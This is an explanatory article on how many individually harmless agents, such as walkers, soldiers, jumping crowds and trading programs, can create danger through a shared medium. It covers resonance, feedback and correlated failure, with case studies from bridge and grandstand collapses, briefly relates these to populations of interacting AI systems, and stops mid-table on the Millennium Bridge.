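# Hazards that arise when many harmless agents act through a shared medium

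## How can harmless parts add up to a dangerous whole?

Large groups of people or machines sometimes produce a danger that no member produces alone. Walkers can set a footbridge swaying, drivers can bring a road to a halt with no accident ahead of them, and trading programs can drive a price down within minutes. Examining any one of those walkers, drivers or programs would reveal nothing wrong. Bridge engineers have worried about crowds since the nineteenth century, and similar problems occur in grandstands, power grids and computer networks. These dangers now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies run large numbers of AI systems that increasingly interact with one another.

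### The basic terms

An *agent* is any unit that acts and responds to its surroundings, such as a walker, a driver, a trading program, or an AI system carrying out a task. The *shared medium* is whatever the agents all act on and respond to. For walkers it is the bridge deck, for drivers the lane, for traders the market price, and for AI agents it may be a common data store. *Coupling* is the influence agents have on one another, which here passes mostly through the medium. When one walker nudges the deck, it moves under everyone, and everyone adjusts a little. Two people at opposite ends of a bridge can therefore affect each other's steps without ever seeing each other.

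An agent is *individually benign* if it causes no harm when it acts alone and would pass any reasonable test run on it alone. This definition excludes faulty parts. An inspector can find a cracked bolt, and replacing it removes the danger. But when a bridge sways under a crowd of benign walkers, replacing one of them with another benign walker doesn't change the sway.

Plain overload is easier to confuse with this kind of hazard, since both depend on numbers. But the load on a deck is just the sum of people's weights, so an engineer who knows the weight of one person can work out how many the deck will hold. Swaying depends on how people move when the deck moves, which can't be learned by weighing them. A deck can therefore swing even when it is easily strong enough to carry its crowd.

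### Swings, bells and damping

If you pull a child on a playground swing to one side and let go without pushing again, she goes back and forth at a steady rate, called the swing's *natural frequency*. LibreTexts' *Resonance*, a page from an open physics textbook, uses the example of a swing that does this once a second. Friction turns some of the motion into heat on every cycle, so the swings gradually shrink. This loss of energy, which makes a disturbance die away, is called *damping*. One small push per cycle is enough to make up for it, and a slightly larger one will send the child higher. *Resonance* is the large response that comes from repeating a push at a structure's natural frequency.

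Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist, described how a boy can ring a church bell so massive that the strongest man could barely move it with one pull. The example appears in *Analysis of Musical Tones by Sympathetic Resonance*, a chapter of his book on the sensations of tone. The boy hangs on the rope while it falls and lets it rise freely. Each pull adds very little speed, but the bell is still swinging when the next pull comes, so the gains accumulate. If he hung on while the rope was rising, his weight would bring the bell to rest. A wider swing loses more energy to the air and the belfry walls, so the swing stops growing once the loss per swing equals what the boy supplies.

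The lower the damping, the more exact the timing must be. A tuning fork loses little energy per cycle, so it rings for a long time and responds only to pitches very close to its own. Helmholtz reported that a piece of wax on one prong, enough to slow the fork by one vibration a second, destroyed its response to a matching fork. A stretched membrane loses its motion quickly and responds to a wider band of pitches.

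### A hundred pushes

The boy at the bell is one agent with good timing, but the effect of a crowd depends heavily on whether its members' timings agree. Suppose 100 agents each push with a strength of 1 unit, at the same frequency. If they push in step, the total is 100 units, but if each picks its timing at random, many pushes oppose one another and the total is typically about 10.

The 10 comes from treating each push as an arrow of length 1, with its direction representing its timing, and laying the arrows end to end. The square of the total length is the sum of each arrow multiplied by itself and by every other arrow. Each of the 100 arrows multiplied by itself gives 1, so these products add up to 100. The products of different arrows are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero. The square of the total is therefore 100 on average, and the typical total is its square root,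 10. For N agents, the total is N when the pushes are synchronized and typically about √N when their timing is random. Complexity Explorer's *Random Walks*, an online course from the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same rule to a walker who takes every step in a random direction. Ten steps typically end 3.16 step-lengths from the start, and a million steps end only 1,000 step-lengths away.

The pushes could still line up by chance, but they very rarely do. Lord Rayleigh's result for the sum of many sound waves, given in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, implies that the chance of N pushes totaling more than R is close to e^(−R²/N) when N is large. With 100 random pushes, the total exceeds 20 about once in 55 tries and 30 about once in 8,000.

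Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, recount that before 2000 engineers paid little attention to the sideways shaking of footbridges. A footstep pushes sideways with roughly a tenth of its downward force, and engineers assumed that uncoordinated steps would cancel out and produce a negligible response. That assumption is sound if the pushes don't depend on how the deck is moving, but walkers feel the deck move and react to it.

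### Four mechanisms

**A command or a common beat** is the most familiar way to lose the protection of random timing. A sergeant's order or the music at a concert gives everybody the same rhythm, and the total force rises from about √N times one person's force towards N times. For 10,000 people, that is an increase by a factor of up to 100. If the beat is also near the structure's natural frequency, resonance makes the response even larger.

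*Synchronisation*, in which agents fall into the same rhythm, can also happen without a leader. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) analyses a model of this among people walking on a bridge. Each walker in the model has a preferred stepping rate, and the bridge's acceleration shifts the timing of their steps by an amount that depends on how strongly they respond to a sideways force. When few people are on the bridge, their steps stay scattered. Above a certain number of people, the bridge begins to oscillate, and that number depends mainly on how widely the walkers' preferred rates vary.

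**Feedback through the medium** needs no coordination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its own input, which can amplify or dampen what the system does. Helmholtz gave an example with a single agent, in which a person holds a thread still with a ring hanging from it and watches the ring. The eye follows the ring, the hand follows the eye, and the hand unintentionally starts to make tiny movements, timed by the ring's motion, that enlarge the swing. People used to attribute this effect to hidden metals or running water.

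Four days after ordinary pedestrians set London's new Millennium Bridge swaying, Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, compared the problem to a number of people standing up at the same time in a small boat. Each person moves to keep from falling, and these movements can add to the rocking that prompted them.

Such reactions can add up even when nobody coordinates them. Belykh and colleagues call the argument that they should cancel "intuitive, yet erroneous", and the sums from the last section show why. Each agent's push can be split into two parts. One part follows the agent's own rhythm, and across the crowd these parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of roughly √N. The other part is a reaction to the medium's motion. Because all the agents react to the same motion, these parts share its timing on average, and their total grows in proportion to N even if no two agents are moving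 together.

**Amplification along a chain** works differently, because the agents respond one after another. Suppose each driver in a line brakes 10 per cent harder than the driver in front. The difference seems harmless in any single pair of cars, but the disturbance grows to 2.6 times its original size after 10 cars and nearly 11 times after 25. If each driver instead brakes 10 per cent less hard, it shrinks to about 7 per cent of its original size after 25 cars. The outcome depends on whether the ratio at each link is above or below 1, and on the number of links. The growth of a disturbance from each vehicle to the one behind is called *string instability*, and it causes jams that form with no visible trigger.

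Errors in text can also accumulate along a chain, though they need not multiply. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After every rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly five points each time. A reviewer who compared one rewrite with the version just before it would have seen only a small loss of accuracy. Current models may well lose less per step.

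**Many agents can react the same way to one signal** without influencing each other, as long as they receive the same information and handle it alike. Hammond and colleagues give the example of traders who all try to sell at once because they follow a common signal and have similar strategies. They add that the problem could grow much worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look diverse from outside. A *correlated failure* occurs when many agents fail at once from a shared cause, such as the same underlying model.

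Many agents that are not identical can still produce a large total error if their individual errors are even slightly correlated. Suppose each of N agents errs by a typical amount of 1, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical size of the total error is then √(N + N(N−1)ρ). For 10,000 independent agents, it is 100. With a correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to detect by comparing two agents, it is about 1,000.

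The mechanisms also mix. A falling price is the result of selling, and it can be the signal for more selling.

### Why feedback can have a sharp critical number

Of these mechanisms, feedback through the medium gives the clearest account of how a crowd can seem perfectly safe at one size and dangerous at a slightly larger one. A structure that sways in one direction obeys, to a good approximation,

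M × acceleration + c₀ × velocity + K × displacement = force from the agents,

where M is the moving mass, K the stiffness and c₀ the natural damping. Now let each agent react to the velocity v of the structure with an average force of −σv. Moving that force to the left-hand side changes the damping and nothing else. Belykh and colleagues write the total damping with N agents as

c = c₀ + Nσ.

If σ is positive, each agent takes energy out of the motion and a larger crowd makes the structure steadier. Belykh and colleagues found that this does happen for some combinations of walking rate and bridge frequency. If σ is negative, each agent pushes the structure the way it is already moving, with a force proportional to the structure's speed, and so feeds energy into the motion. This is *negative damping*. The total damping then reaches zero at

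N = −c₀/σ,

and this is the *critical number*, above which disturbances grow instead of dying away.

An example with invented figures shows how sharp the threshold is. Let c₀ be 100 and σ be −0.5, so that the critical number is 200. With 150 agents, the damping c is 25, a quarter of its natural value, and a disturbance still dies away but takes four times as long as it would on the empty structure. With 199 agents, the damping is 0.5 and a disturbance fades very slowly. With 201, it is −0.5 and even the smallest disturbance grows, because the size of the sway changes over time t as e^(−ct/2M) and c is now negative. The last two agents to arrive behave exactly like the others, and each arrival lowers the damping by the same 0.5, so a disturbance can start to grow without any sudden change in the crowd's behaviour.

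The sway does not keep growing forever. Once it is large, people change how they walk, and in simulations by Belykh and colleagues this usually capped the sway. The critical number is also less exact in practice than in the formula, because σ is an average over people who keep their balance in different ways and over moments when the same person adds more or less energy. In the same simulations, the critical number varied widely. A threshold also does not prove that feedback caused the sway, because the synchronisation model has a critical number too.

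Testing agents one at a time can miss the danger because the quantity that matters, σ, describes a response to motion. On a still floor, v is zero, so the force −σv is also zero, and a walker with a dangerous σ looks the same as a walker with a safe one. A tester can measure σ with one person, but only by moving the floor, and would have to suspect the problem first. Even then, the critical number also depends on c₀, which is a property of the structure, not the walker.

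AI developers are in something like this position. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact with one another in use. A system can therefore work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They also warn that small, continuous changes in the parts of a network can cause sudden changes in the whole. A *single-model test* evaluates one AI system without the other agents it will interact with. A *deployed population* is all the AI agents in use at one time that can affect one another, whoever runs them. If AI brings a sudden danger, is it more likely to come from a single model that has become dangerous in itself, or from a deployed population in which every model has passed its single-model tests?

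## What part did marching soldiers play in the Broughton and Angers bridge collapses?

The rule that soldiers should not march in step over a bridge goes back to the collapse of two suspension bridges while troops were crossing them, at Broughton near Manchester in 1831 and at Angers in western France in 1850. In both collapses, the part that broke was already weak and lay at an anchorage, where nobody crossing could see it. Neither is therefore a pure case of harmless actions combining into a danger, and the marching mattered much more at Broughton than at Angers.

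### Broughton, 12 April 1831

John Fitzgerald, a landowner with a colliery nearby, built the Broughton bridge in 1826 and charged a toll to cross it. Grace's Guide's *Broughton Suspension Bridge*, a page from an encyclopaedia of British industrial history, gives a span of 144 feet 6 inches. The deck hung from two pairs of iron chains, which passed over an iron tower at each end and ran down into heavy masonry. The sloping stretch of chain between tower and ground, called the back stay, holds the tower upright against the pull of the deck.

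Soon after noon on 12 April 1831, 74 men of the 60th Rifle Corps were returning to barracks from an exercise on Kersal Moor. They marched onto the Broughton bridge four abreast and felt it begin to vibrate in time with their footsteps. This amused them, and some started whistling a marching tune. They playfully matched their steps to the motion, and it grew. The drill had given them a common beat at the start, but now they were also taking their timing from the deck.

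The front of the column had just reached the Pendleton bank when the men heard a noise like an irregular volley of musketry. One end of the bridge dropped into the river and took a large piece of the stone pier with it. According to a Lancaster Gazette report reprinted by Grace's Guide, about 40 men fell into the water or got tangled in the railings. The river was only about two feet deep, and nobody died. Six men went to hospital with broken limbs, and fourteen others had cuts and bruises. Later retellings exaggerated the accident. *Angers*, a military engineering museum's account of the French disaster (Musée du Génie), puts the Broughton dead at 40, probably by counting the men who fell as deaths.

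Investigators traced the failure to a bolt that fastened one of the back stays to its anchorage. The builders had used one bolt there instead of two, and it was badly forged. Several other bolts had bent without breaking. The engineer Eaton Hodgkinson had already given a paper in February 1828 on the bridge's strength and how it might fail. He doubted that the stay chains were as strong as the chains carrying the deck, and he wanted rigorous tests of them, which nobody carried out. He visited the site straight after the collapse and reported that the chain had broken near its underground end, where a construction mistake seemed to have weakened it. The investigators concluded that the vibration had triggered the failure, but that the bolt would have broken eventually anyway.

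Charles Stewart Drewry tried to calculate how much the marching contributed to the collapse in his 1832 book on suspension bridges, in a passage that Manchester Victorian Architects' *Suspension Bridge, Broughton* reproduces. He estimated that the bridge weighed about 43 tons and the 60 men he believed were on it weighed 4.8 tons, for a total of about 48 tons. Because the chains pulled at a shallow angle, the tension in them was 1.55 times the weight they held up, or 74.4 tons. Two bolts shared this tension. The figure below for the empty bridge is calculated from the same numbers.

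| Load on one holding bolt | Tons |
|---|---|
| The most that Drewry thought prudent, even for a sound bolt | 18 |
| Empty bridge | 33 |
| Bridge with 60 men standing still | 37 |
| Breaking strength of a bolt made of good iron | 69 |

Drewry inferred that the marching added about 30 tons to the load on the bolt that broke. The same men standing still added less than 4 tons. Adding 30 tons by weight alone would have taken about 500 more soldiers.

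That estimate assumes the bolt was sound, but Drewry reported that it was said to be bad iron, with a grainy fracture like that of cast iron. If the flawed bolt could carry only 45 tons, the vibration needed to add just 8 tons. The marching therefore needed to add at most about 30 tons, and the true figure may have been much smaller. The bent bolts don't show how much the marching added either, because Drewry thought that a bolt of this size would be on the verge of bending at 18 tons, and the empty bridge loaded each one with nearly twice that.

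His figures support the investigators' view that the bolt was bound to fail. But it had held for about five years, and 60 men standing still would have raised the load on it by only about a ninth, so it is hard to explain why it snapped at that moment without the vibration. A properly designed anchorage, however, would probably have withstood the soldiers' marching. Drewry wanted bolts 3½ inches thick instead of 2, with three times the cross-section. When workmen repaired the bridge that summer, they also removed similar defective joints from the chains that had held. Even so, the owners later propped the deck from below when they expected crowds, particularly for the Manchester races.

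### Angers, 16 April 1850

The Basse-Chaîne bridge at Angers crossed the River Maine in a single span of 102 metres and hung from iron-wire cables. On the morning of 16 April 1850, the third battalion of the 11th Light Infantry reached it during a violent storm, just after a squadron of hussars had crossed safely in the other direction. The lieutenant-colonel in command later wrote that the wind made the floor of the bridge rise and fall so much that he could hardly stay on his horse.

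One of the cables on the right bank broke inside its anchorage, three or four metres underground, while 483 soldiers were on the deck. The cable beside it broke about a second later. That end of the deck fell, and the men slid into the river with packs on their backs and bayonets fixed. Parisian Fields' *The Mystery of the Missing Suspension Bridges of Paris*, a blog article that draws on Tom Peters's history of early suspension bridges, gives 478 soldiers crossing and 226 dead. The Musée du Génie puts the dead at 222 soldiers, or 226 according to other sources, plus two toll collectors.

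Witnesses disagreed on whether the men were in step. The lieutenant-colonel wrote that he had stopped the band and broken the step, as was usual on bridges. Structurae (2002), a database of engineering structures, accepts his account. But in an account printed by Musée du Génie, Charles Duban, a corporal in the battalion, blamed his commander for letting the men cross without spacing them out or breaking step. He added that no regulation required it at the time.

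Both men are imperfect witnesses. The lieutenant-colonel had his own conduct to defend. Duban had gone ahead with the advance party to fetch bread and arrange lodgings. His memoirs did not appear until 1896, and he put the battalion's losses at nearly 400 men, far above the official count. But he agrees that the column went onto the bridge without drums or bugles.

*La construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine*, from the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire, records that the commission of inquiry listed marching in cadence among the causes. If the officers did order the men to break step, many may not have been able to hear or follow the order in the storm.

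The soldiers could also have obeyed the order and still ended up moving together. Survivors said they had walked as if drunk and could barely keep from falling to one side and then the other. When a deck tips to the left, everyone on it has to brace at the same moment, and when it tips back they all have to shift again, so a swaying deck can make men move in time even after their band has stopped playing. The commission similarly concluded that the storm had started the sway and that the soldiers had increased it by moving from side to side to stay upright.

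This is feedback through the shared medium, and the survivors' accounts fit it well. But they can't show how large the effect was, because nobody measured the sway and the wind was pushing on the deck throughout, with the men's bodies adding to the area it pushed against. Balancing also doesn't always make a sway worse.

The state of the cables is much better established. The builders had divided each cable into strands below ground and set the strands in lime mortar to keep water away from the iron. The mortar did not always stick to the wires, so water seeped in and rusted them where no inspector could reach. The bridge had met its specification and passed its acceptance tests when new, so the trial in 1851 did not blame the engineers. The commission, in a passage that Parisian Fields quotes from Peters, blamed "a structural fault in the system itself". French builders had used the same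 kind of anchorage in hundreds of bridges since 1831, and all of them now needed inspection. Many bridges that looked sound shared this hidden weakness, although rust would have brought each to its breaking point at a different time.

It is uncertain how much marching contributed to the Angers collapse. Two other battalions of the regiment had reportedly crossed earlier the same day, so the rusted cables could still carry troops, and the hussars had crossed in the storm. The new condition seems to have been a full battalion on the bridge in a violent wind, but comparing the crossings can't separate the effect of the soldiers' weight from that of their movements or the gusts. Structurae lists overloading as a cause alongside the rust. Marching in step is the least certain of the possible causes. Even if the men did step together, they may have done so because the bridge was already swaying.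 The order of events at Broughton is much clearer, because the vibration began while the soldiers were marching and grew when they encouraged it.

### What breaking step removes, and what it leaves

Many histories say that after the Broughton collapse the British Army ordered troops to break step on bridges, though Live Science's *Why Do Soldiers Break Stride On A Bridge?* says only that it "reportedly" did so. In France, according to the Musée du Génie, the drill regulations after Angers were more explicit that troops should break step before stepping onto a bridge. The wording suggests that some such practice already existed, which supports the lieutenant-colonel's account over Duban's on that point.

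Breaking step works because it stops the men from pushing in time with each other. If each man's push counts as 1 unit, random timing typically cuts the total for 60 men from 60 units to about 8. If the extra load on the Broughton bolt had fallen in the same proportion, Drewry's 30 tons would have been about 4. For the 483 men at Angers, the total falls from 483 units to about 22.

Breaking step also removes the steady beat that resonance needs. Scientific American's *Suspension Bridges*, an 1852 summary of research on why such bridges fail, warned that troops marching in step are extremely dangerous if their rhythm matches any of the frequencies at which the bridge can vibrate. A bridge has several such frequencies, so an officer can't be sure that a slower or faster march would be safe. Telling the men to walk out of step is simpler and requires no knowledge of the bridge.

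An order to break step doesn't reduce the soldiers' weight and, more importantly, doesn't stop them from responding to a deck that is already moving. It can scatter their timing on a still deck, but on a swaying one they fall back into time as they try to keep their balance, and an officer can't usefully order them not to do that. Suppose that each of the 483 men puts just a tenth of a unit of force into bracing against the sway, all at the same moments. Together they produce 48 units, more than twice what their random footsteps produce.

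Spacing the men out is a different kind of precaution, because having half as many men on the deck halves both their weight and the force from their balancing, whatever is giving them their rhythm. Some accounts of Angers say that the soldiers had orders to do this as well, although Duban denied that it happened. Spacing would have helped there even if the soldiers were taking their rhythm from the movement of the deck. It would also help with ordinary pedestrians, who have no march to break and whose balancing can be enough to amplify a sway, as happened in London in 2000.

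## How does a jumping crowd shake a grandstand or a building?

An officer can tell soldiers to break step, but people at a concert or a football match want to move together, and they keep time with the music or drums. Jumping also puts a harsher load on the structure than marching does, because both feet leave the floor and the whole body comes down at once.

### The force from one jumper

Suppose a woman jumps twice a second, or at 2 hertz (Hz), and her feet are on the floor for a third of each cycle. Over a whole cycle, the force on the floor must average her body weight, because otherwise she would end up higher or lower after every jump. She exerts no force on the floor while she is in the air, so the average force while her feet are down is three times her weight.

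The force also rises and falls during each landing. Engineers usually model it as half a sine wave, which has a peak 1.57 times its average, so the peak is 4.7 times her weight. If she weighs 75 kg, she briefly presses as hard as a resting load of about 350 kg. In general, the peak is π/(2α) times body weight, where α is the share of the cycle that the feet spend on the floor. Lower jumps, with the feet down half the time, give a peak of 3.1 times body weight.

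These separate thumps are very different from a smooth push up and down, and the difference allows a 2 Hz song to disturb structures with much higher natural frequencies. Any force that repeats twice a second is the sum of a steady force and smooth waves at 2 Hz, 4 Hz, 6 Hz and so on. Engineers call these multiples of the beat its *harmonics*. Ignoring the sign, the size of the nth harmonic, in multiples of body weight, is

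2cos(nπα) / (1 − (2nα)²),

or π/2 where 2nα equals 1. For the woman with α = 1/3, this gives 1.8 at 2 Hz, 1.29 at 4 Hz and 0.67 at 6 Hz.

A crowd jumping twice a second can also build up vibration in floors with higher natural frequencies. A 4 Hz floor completes exactly two cycles between landings and a 6 Hz floor completes three, so each landing adds to the motion left by the last. A playground swing responds the same way if you push it only on every second swing, because each push still comes at the right moment.

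People can often make a grandstand resonate by jumping in time. *Dynamic performance requirements for permanent grandstands subject to crowd action* (2008), published by the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, gives typical frequencies of 1.5 to 3 Hz for the movement of excited crowds and 2.5 to 6.5 Hz for the vertical natural frequencies of stands with an overhanging tier. Jumping also produces forces at multiples of its own frequency. The second harmonic covers 3 to 6 Hz and the third covers 4.5 to 9 Hz, so every stand in the 2.5 to 6.5 Hz range will resonate at some tempo that people can jump to. *The Dynamic Characteristics and Serviceability of Long Span Multi-purpose Hall* (2003) reports measurements from a pop concert in a Korean hall with a 33-metre span. The floor resonated when the second harmonic came near its natural frequency.

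### How well a crowd keeps time

People who try to jump together never manage it perfectly, so the force per person falls as the group grows. To measure this drop, Tianjian Ji and Brian Ellis took about 60 students and staff to a full-size steel-framed test building at Cardington in England in 1997. Their paper *Experimental Determination of the Dynamic Crowd Effect* describes how groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 people jumped to a beat from an electronic keyboard, at one tempo that would make the floor resonate and another that would not.

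Ellis and Ji (2002), in *Loads generated by jumping crowds*, combined these results with a second round of tests from 2001. They worked out the force from how far the floor moved and fitted a curve to each harmonic. For a group of p people, the force per person is 1.61 × p^(−0.082) body weights at the frequency of the beat, 0.94 × p^(−0.24) at twice that frequency and 0.44 × p^(−0.31) at three times it.

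| People jumping | Force per person at the beat | At twice the beat | At three times the beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 1.14 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

When 64 people jump to a beat, their imperfect timing reduces the force per person at the beat frequency by only 29 per cent. Together they produce about 73 body weights, compared with 103 if their timing were perfect and about 13 if it were random. Imperfect timing reduces the higher harmonics much more, because the same error is a larger share of a shorter cycle. Landing 50 milliseconds late is a tenth of a cycle at 2 Hz but three-tenths at 6 Hz.

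Coordination holds up this well because people correct themselves. Someone who lands late hurries the next jump to get back to the beat. When the two engineers later simulated the tests without this correction, the force fell much further with group size than in the real measurements. They also simulated crowds of up to 8,192 people, and the force per person at the beat levelled off at 1.40 body weights once the crowd was large. That is higher than the fitted curve gives for 64 real people, so the exact value should be treated with caution, but the levelling off means that a huge crowd can't be relied on to lose its rhythm.

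Distance can make a crowd's jumping less synchronised. Sound takes about a quarter of a second to travel 85 metres, so people jumping at 2 Hz to the same loudspeaker may land half a cycle apart if they are at opposite ends of a large stand. The Cardington volunteers were also all jumping and trying to keep time, which few audiences do for long. *Experimental determination of crowd load and coherency*, a study of people jumping on a rigid sloping stand, called the load models of its day overly conservative. However, McDonald (2015), in a thesis on jumping and bobbing, notes that people in crowds often synchronise with one another and that measurements from groups are scarce.

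### Spectators who stay still

People who sit or stand quietly can reduce the shaking. Their legs, spines and soft tissue give a little as the stand moves and absorb some of its energy, so their σ is positive in the damping formula c = c₀ + Nσ. *Modal Analysis Topics, Volume 3*, a collection of papers on structural vibration, includes calculations for a structure carrying up to 250 kg of stationary people, or about three people. In these calculations, the people reduced the structure's response in every case, and larger groups tended to reduce it more.

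At resonance, the size of the sway is roughly proportional to the force divided by the damping, so the proportion of people jumping can matter more than the size of the crowd. Suppose, with invented figures, that an empty stand has 2 units of damping and that 100 people jump on it. The sway is 100/2, or 50. If another 100 people come in and sit down, raising the damping to 5, the sway falls to 20. If a song then gets the seated people jumping too, the force doubles and the damping falls back to 2. The sway rises to 100, five times what it was when half of the same 200 people were seated.

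An ordinary match is therefore a poor test of whether a stand is suitable for a concert. A stand may have held full crowds for years without trouble because most of the spectators were sitting down.

### What engineers check

*Design charts for the assessment of grandstands subject to dynamic crowd action* describes two ways for engineers to show that a permanent stand is acceptable under British guidance. Route 1 considers only the stand's lowest relevant natural frequency. If the stand is stiff enough, this frequency is too high for the crowd to excite strongly. A stand above 6 Hz, for example, avoids the first two harmonics of any crowd moving at 3 Hz or less, though the weaker third harmonic can still match it. Route 2 takes more work because the engineer must predict how much the stand will vibrate and compare the result with limits for comfort and safety, but a stand that fails Route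 1 may still pass Route 2.

Route 2 also lets an engineer calculate the effect of keeping some rows empty. Empty rows clearly help if the people kept out would have jumped, but if they would have sat quietly, the stand loses the damping their bodies would have provided.

In *Belasting door springende mensen op tribunes*, a report by the research institute TNO for the Dutch government, Bronkhorst, Weijs and colleagues (2025) suggest a higher frequency for a related purpose. They propose that designers may use a simple static load instead of a full vibration analysis if the structure's natural frequency is above 8.4 Hz. Below that, resonance could add too much to the load.

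### The tower in Seoul

Resonance from a small group of people seems to have caused the evacuation of a skyscraper. At about ten in the morning on 5 July 2011, Techno Mart, a 39-storey tower in Seoul, began to shake up and down for 10 to 15 minutes. *Vertical Shaking Accident and Cause Investigation of 39-story Office Building* (Chung, Park and Woo, 2016) reports that the press speculated about sinking foundations, wind and the weather before any experts had looked for the source. The owner first suspected loud music from the gym or the cinemas, according to The Register's *Boxing boomers bounced building in Seoul* (2011).

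Suspicion then fell on a class doing Tae Bo, a mix of aerobics and martial arts, in the gym on the 12th floor. Two weeks later, investigators repeated the session in front of journalists, and the tower shook similarly. The class had 17 people according to Naharnet's *Gym Workout Caused Tremor at Seoul Building*, or 23 according to a Korean news report quoted in *Resonance: Aerobic exercisers shake skyscraper* (2011).

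Kim (2011), in *You should not run at a fitness center*, a newspaper column from before the re-enactment, dismissed as scientifically incorrect the idea that such a tiny force could set off a catastrophic vibration. Kim was right that the vibration did not threaten the structure. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Vertical Vibration Control of a Tall Building Structure with Hybrid Control System*, report that the peak acceleration in the re-enactment was 7 centimetres per second squared, less than a hundredth of gravity, and that the building moved by less than a quarter of a millimetre. This motion slightly exceeds the comfort standard for offices.

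The same article gives enough figures to check whether a gym class could move the tower even that much. The whole building naturally stretches and shortens at 2.7 Hz, with 8,529 tonnes effectively taking part in the motion. If 17 people of 70 kg jump as well together as the Cardington groups did, their force rises and falls by about 15 kilonewtons, the weight of one and a half tonnes. The 12th floor moves only about 0.3 times as much as the top, so jumping there has proportionally less effect. Without resonance, the top would accelerate by about 0.05 centimetres per second squared, too little to notice. But the tower's damping is only 0.3 per cent of the amount that would stop it oscillating altogether, and at exact resonance such low damping multiplies the response by up to 167. That gives about 9 centimetres per second squared, close to the measured 7. The agreement is partly luck, since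 the estimate is rough and Tae Bo isn't all jumping, but the force is clearly of the right order of magnitude.

Other measurements support the exercise class as the cause. *Field Measurements for Identification of the Vibration Accident Cause* (2013) reports tests of both the exercise and a cinema with moving seats, and identifies the exercise as the trigger of the resonance. Woo and colleagues also had ten people jump on the 40th floor at 2.7 Hz, and instruments 28 floors below recorded an acceleration of 3 centimetres per second squared.

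The main weakness is that a re-enactment can show only that the class could have shaken the tower, and the building responded far more strongly when people moved to a metronome than when they exercised normally, probably because of its low damping. A tempo of 162 beats a minute matches 2.7 Hz, and by calculation a tempo one beat a minute faster or slower would cut the eventual response by more than half. A class could meet every week without finding the right tempo, and would then have to hold it for about a minute before the motion built up fully. That makes the event unusual, which fits a building that had stood for years, but the class would have needed remarkably steady timing for the shaking to last ten minutes. UPI (2011) quoted a professor helping the owner with the demonstration, who said experiments had "partly proved" the connection. The later measurements make a stronger case,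 and none of the rival explanations has comparable evidence.

Investigators reached a similar conclusion about another Seoul building. SBS Star's *Experts Conclude That Tremors at SM Ent. Building* reports that they blamed synchronised dance practice for the tremors there. Lee Sang-hyun, one of the Techno Mart researchers, led that investigation, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

### The stand in Nijmegen

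On 17 October 2021, visiting supporters of the Dutch football club Vitesse celebrated a 1–0 win at NEC Nijmegen by jumping in unison in front of their players. The concrete under the first three rows broke. DutchNews' *Investigation into collapse of stand at NEC Nijmegen's stadium after match* (2021) reports that a container beneath the stand broke the supporters' fall and nobody was hurt.

Resonance played little part in the collapse of the grandstand element at De Goffert. *Instorting tribune-element de Goffert* (Middelkoop, 2021), which presents the investigating engineers' preliminary findings, gives the jumping frequency as about 2 Hz and the natural frequency of the broken element as about 10 Hz. The fifth harmonic of 2 Hz is 10 Hz, but ordinary timing errors in a crowd almost eliminate that harmonic. The element moved down as people landed and up as they took off.

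Even so, the load was too large. The weight of the 93 people on the element came to about 400 kg per square metre, which was all the designers had allowed for, and jumping added to that. Bronkhorst and colleagues report that investigators later estimated the total load at about 9 kilonewtons per square metre, against a design load of 4.

The element's designers had also made an error, spreading the steel reinforcement evenly although the front row had to withstand much more tension than the third. Investigators found hundreds of unrepaired cracks and dozens of repaired ones in the lowest elements around the stadium. Middelkoop calls the cracking a clearly visible sign of a possible safety problem, and blames the collapse on the combination of the overload and the design error. A coordinated crowd also broke a weak part at Broughton, but in Nijmegen anyone inspecting the concrete could have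 seen the warning signs.

Bronkhorst and colleagues trace the Dutch design load to a 1989 report that mistakenly treated a packed, motionless crowd as the worst case, on the grounds that moving people need more room and their movements partly even out. One of the studies behind that reasoning had found that movements don't even out in this way when people jump on the spot. In 33 more recent measurements at Dutch football matches, jumping multiplied the effect of the crowd's weight by between 1.4 and 2.6. Five people of 85 kg on a square metre weigh about 4.2 kilonewtons, so at the top of that range they would load the stand with nearly 11 kilonewtons, compared with the 4 or 5 that the current rules require.

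The TNO report proposes separate load classes for places where crowds may jump together. According to the report, this has become much more likely with the rise of "ultras", organised groups of fans whose leaders direct the jumping with loudspeakers and drums. The researchers would rather have stands that can withstand the jumping, and would have stadium managers restrict the drums or the leaders only where owners can't practicably strengthen an existing stand.

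## How did ordinary walkers make the Millennium Bridge sway?

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, swayed so badly on its opening day in June 2000 that it closed two days later, although the people on it were not marching in step or jumping. Over the following months of tests, engineers measured how hard walkers push on a moving deck. Their measurements provide real values for the damping formula c = c₀ + Nσ.

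### The opening day

The engineering firm Arup designed the bridge with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. It is a very shallow suspension bridge, with cables that rise only 2.3 metres over the centre span. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two Arup engineers, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed the bridge on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 on it at once.

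When large groups crossed, the deck moved sideways much more than the designers had expected. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, give the largest displacements as about 70 millimetres on the centre span and 50 on the south span. The sway came and went during the day, appearing when many people were on the bridge and dying down when some of them left or stopped walking. It stopped growing beyond a certain point because people could hardly walk and held on to the balustrades. The up-and-down movement stayed within the limits the designers had predicted.

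A person who takes two steps a second pushes the deck left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways push repeats once a second (1 Hz). The bridge's three spans have different natural frequencies for sideways movement.

| Span | Length | Lowest sideways frequency |
|---|---|---|
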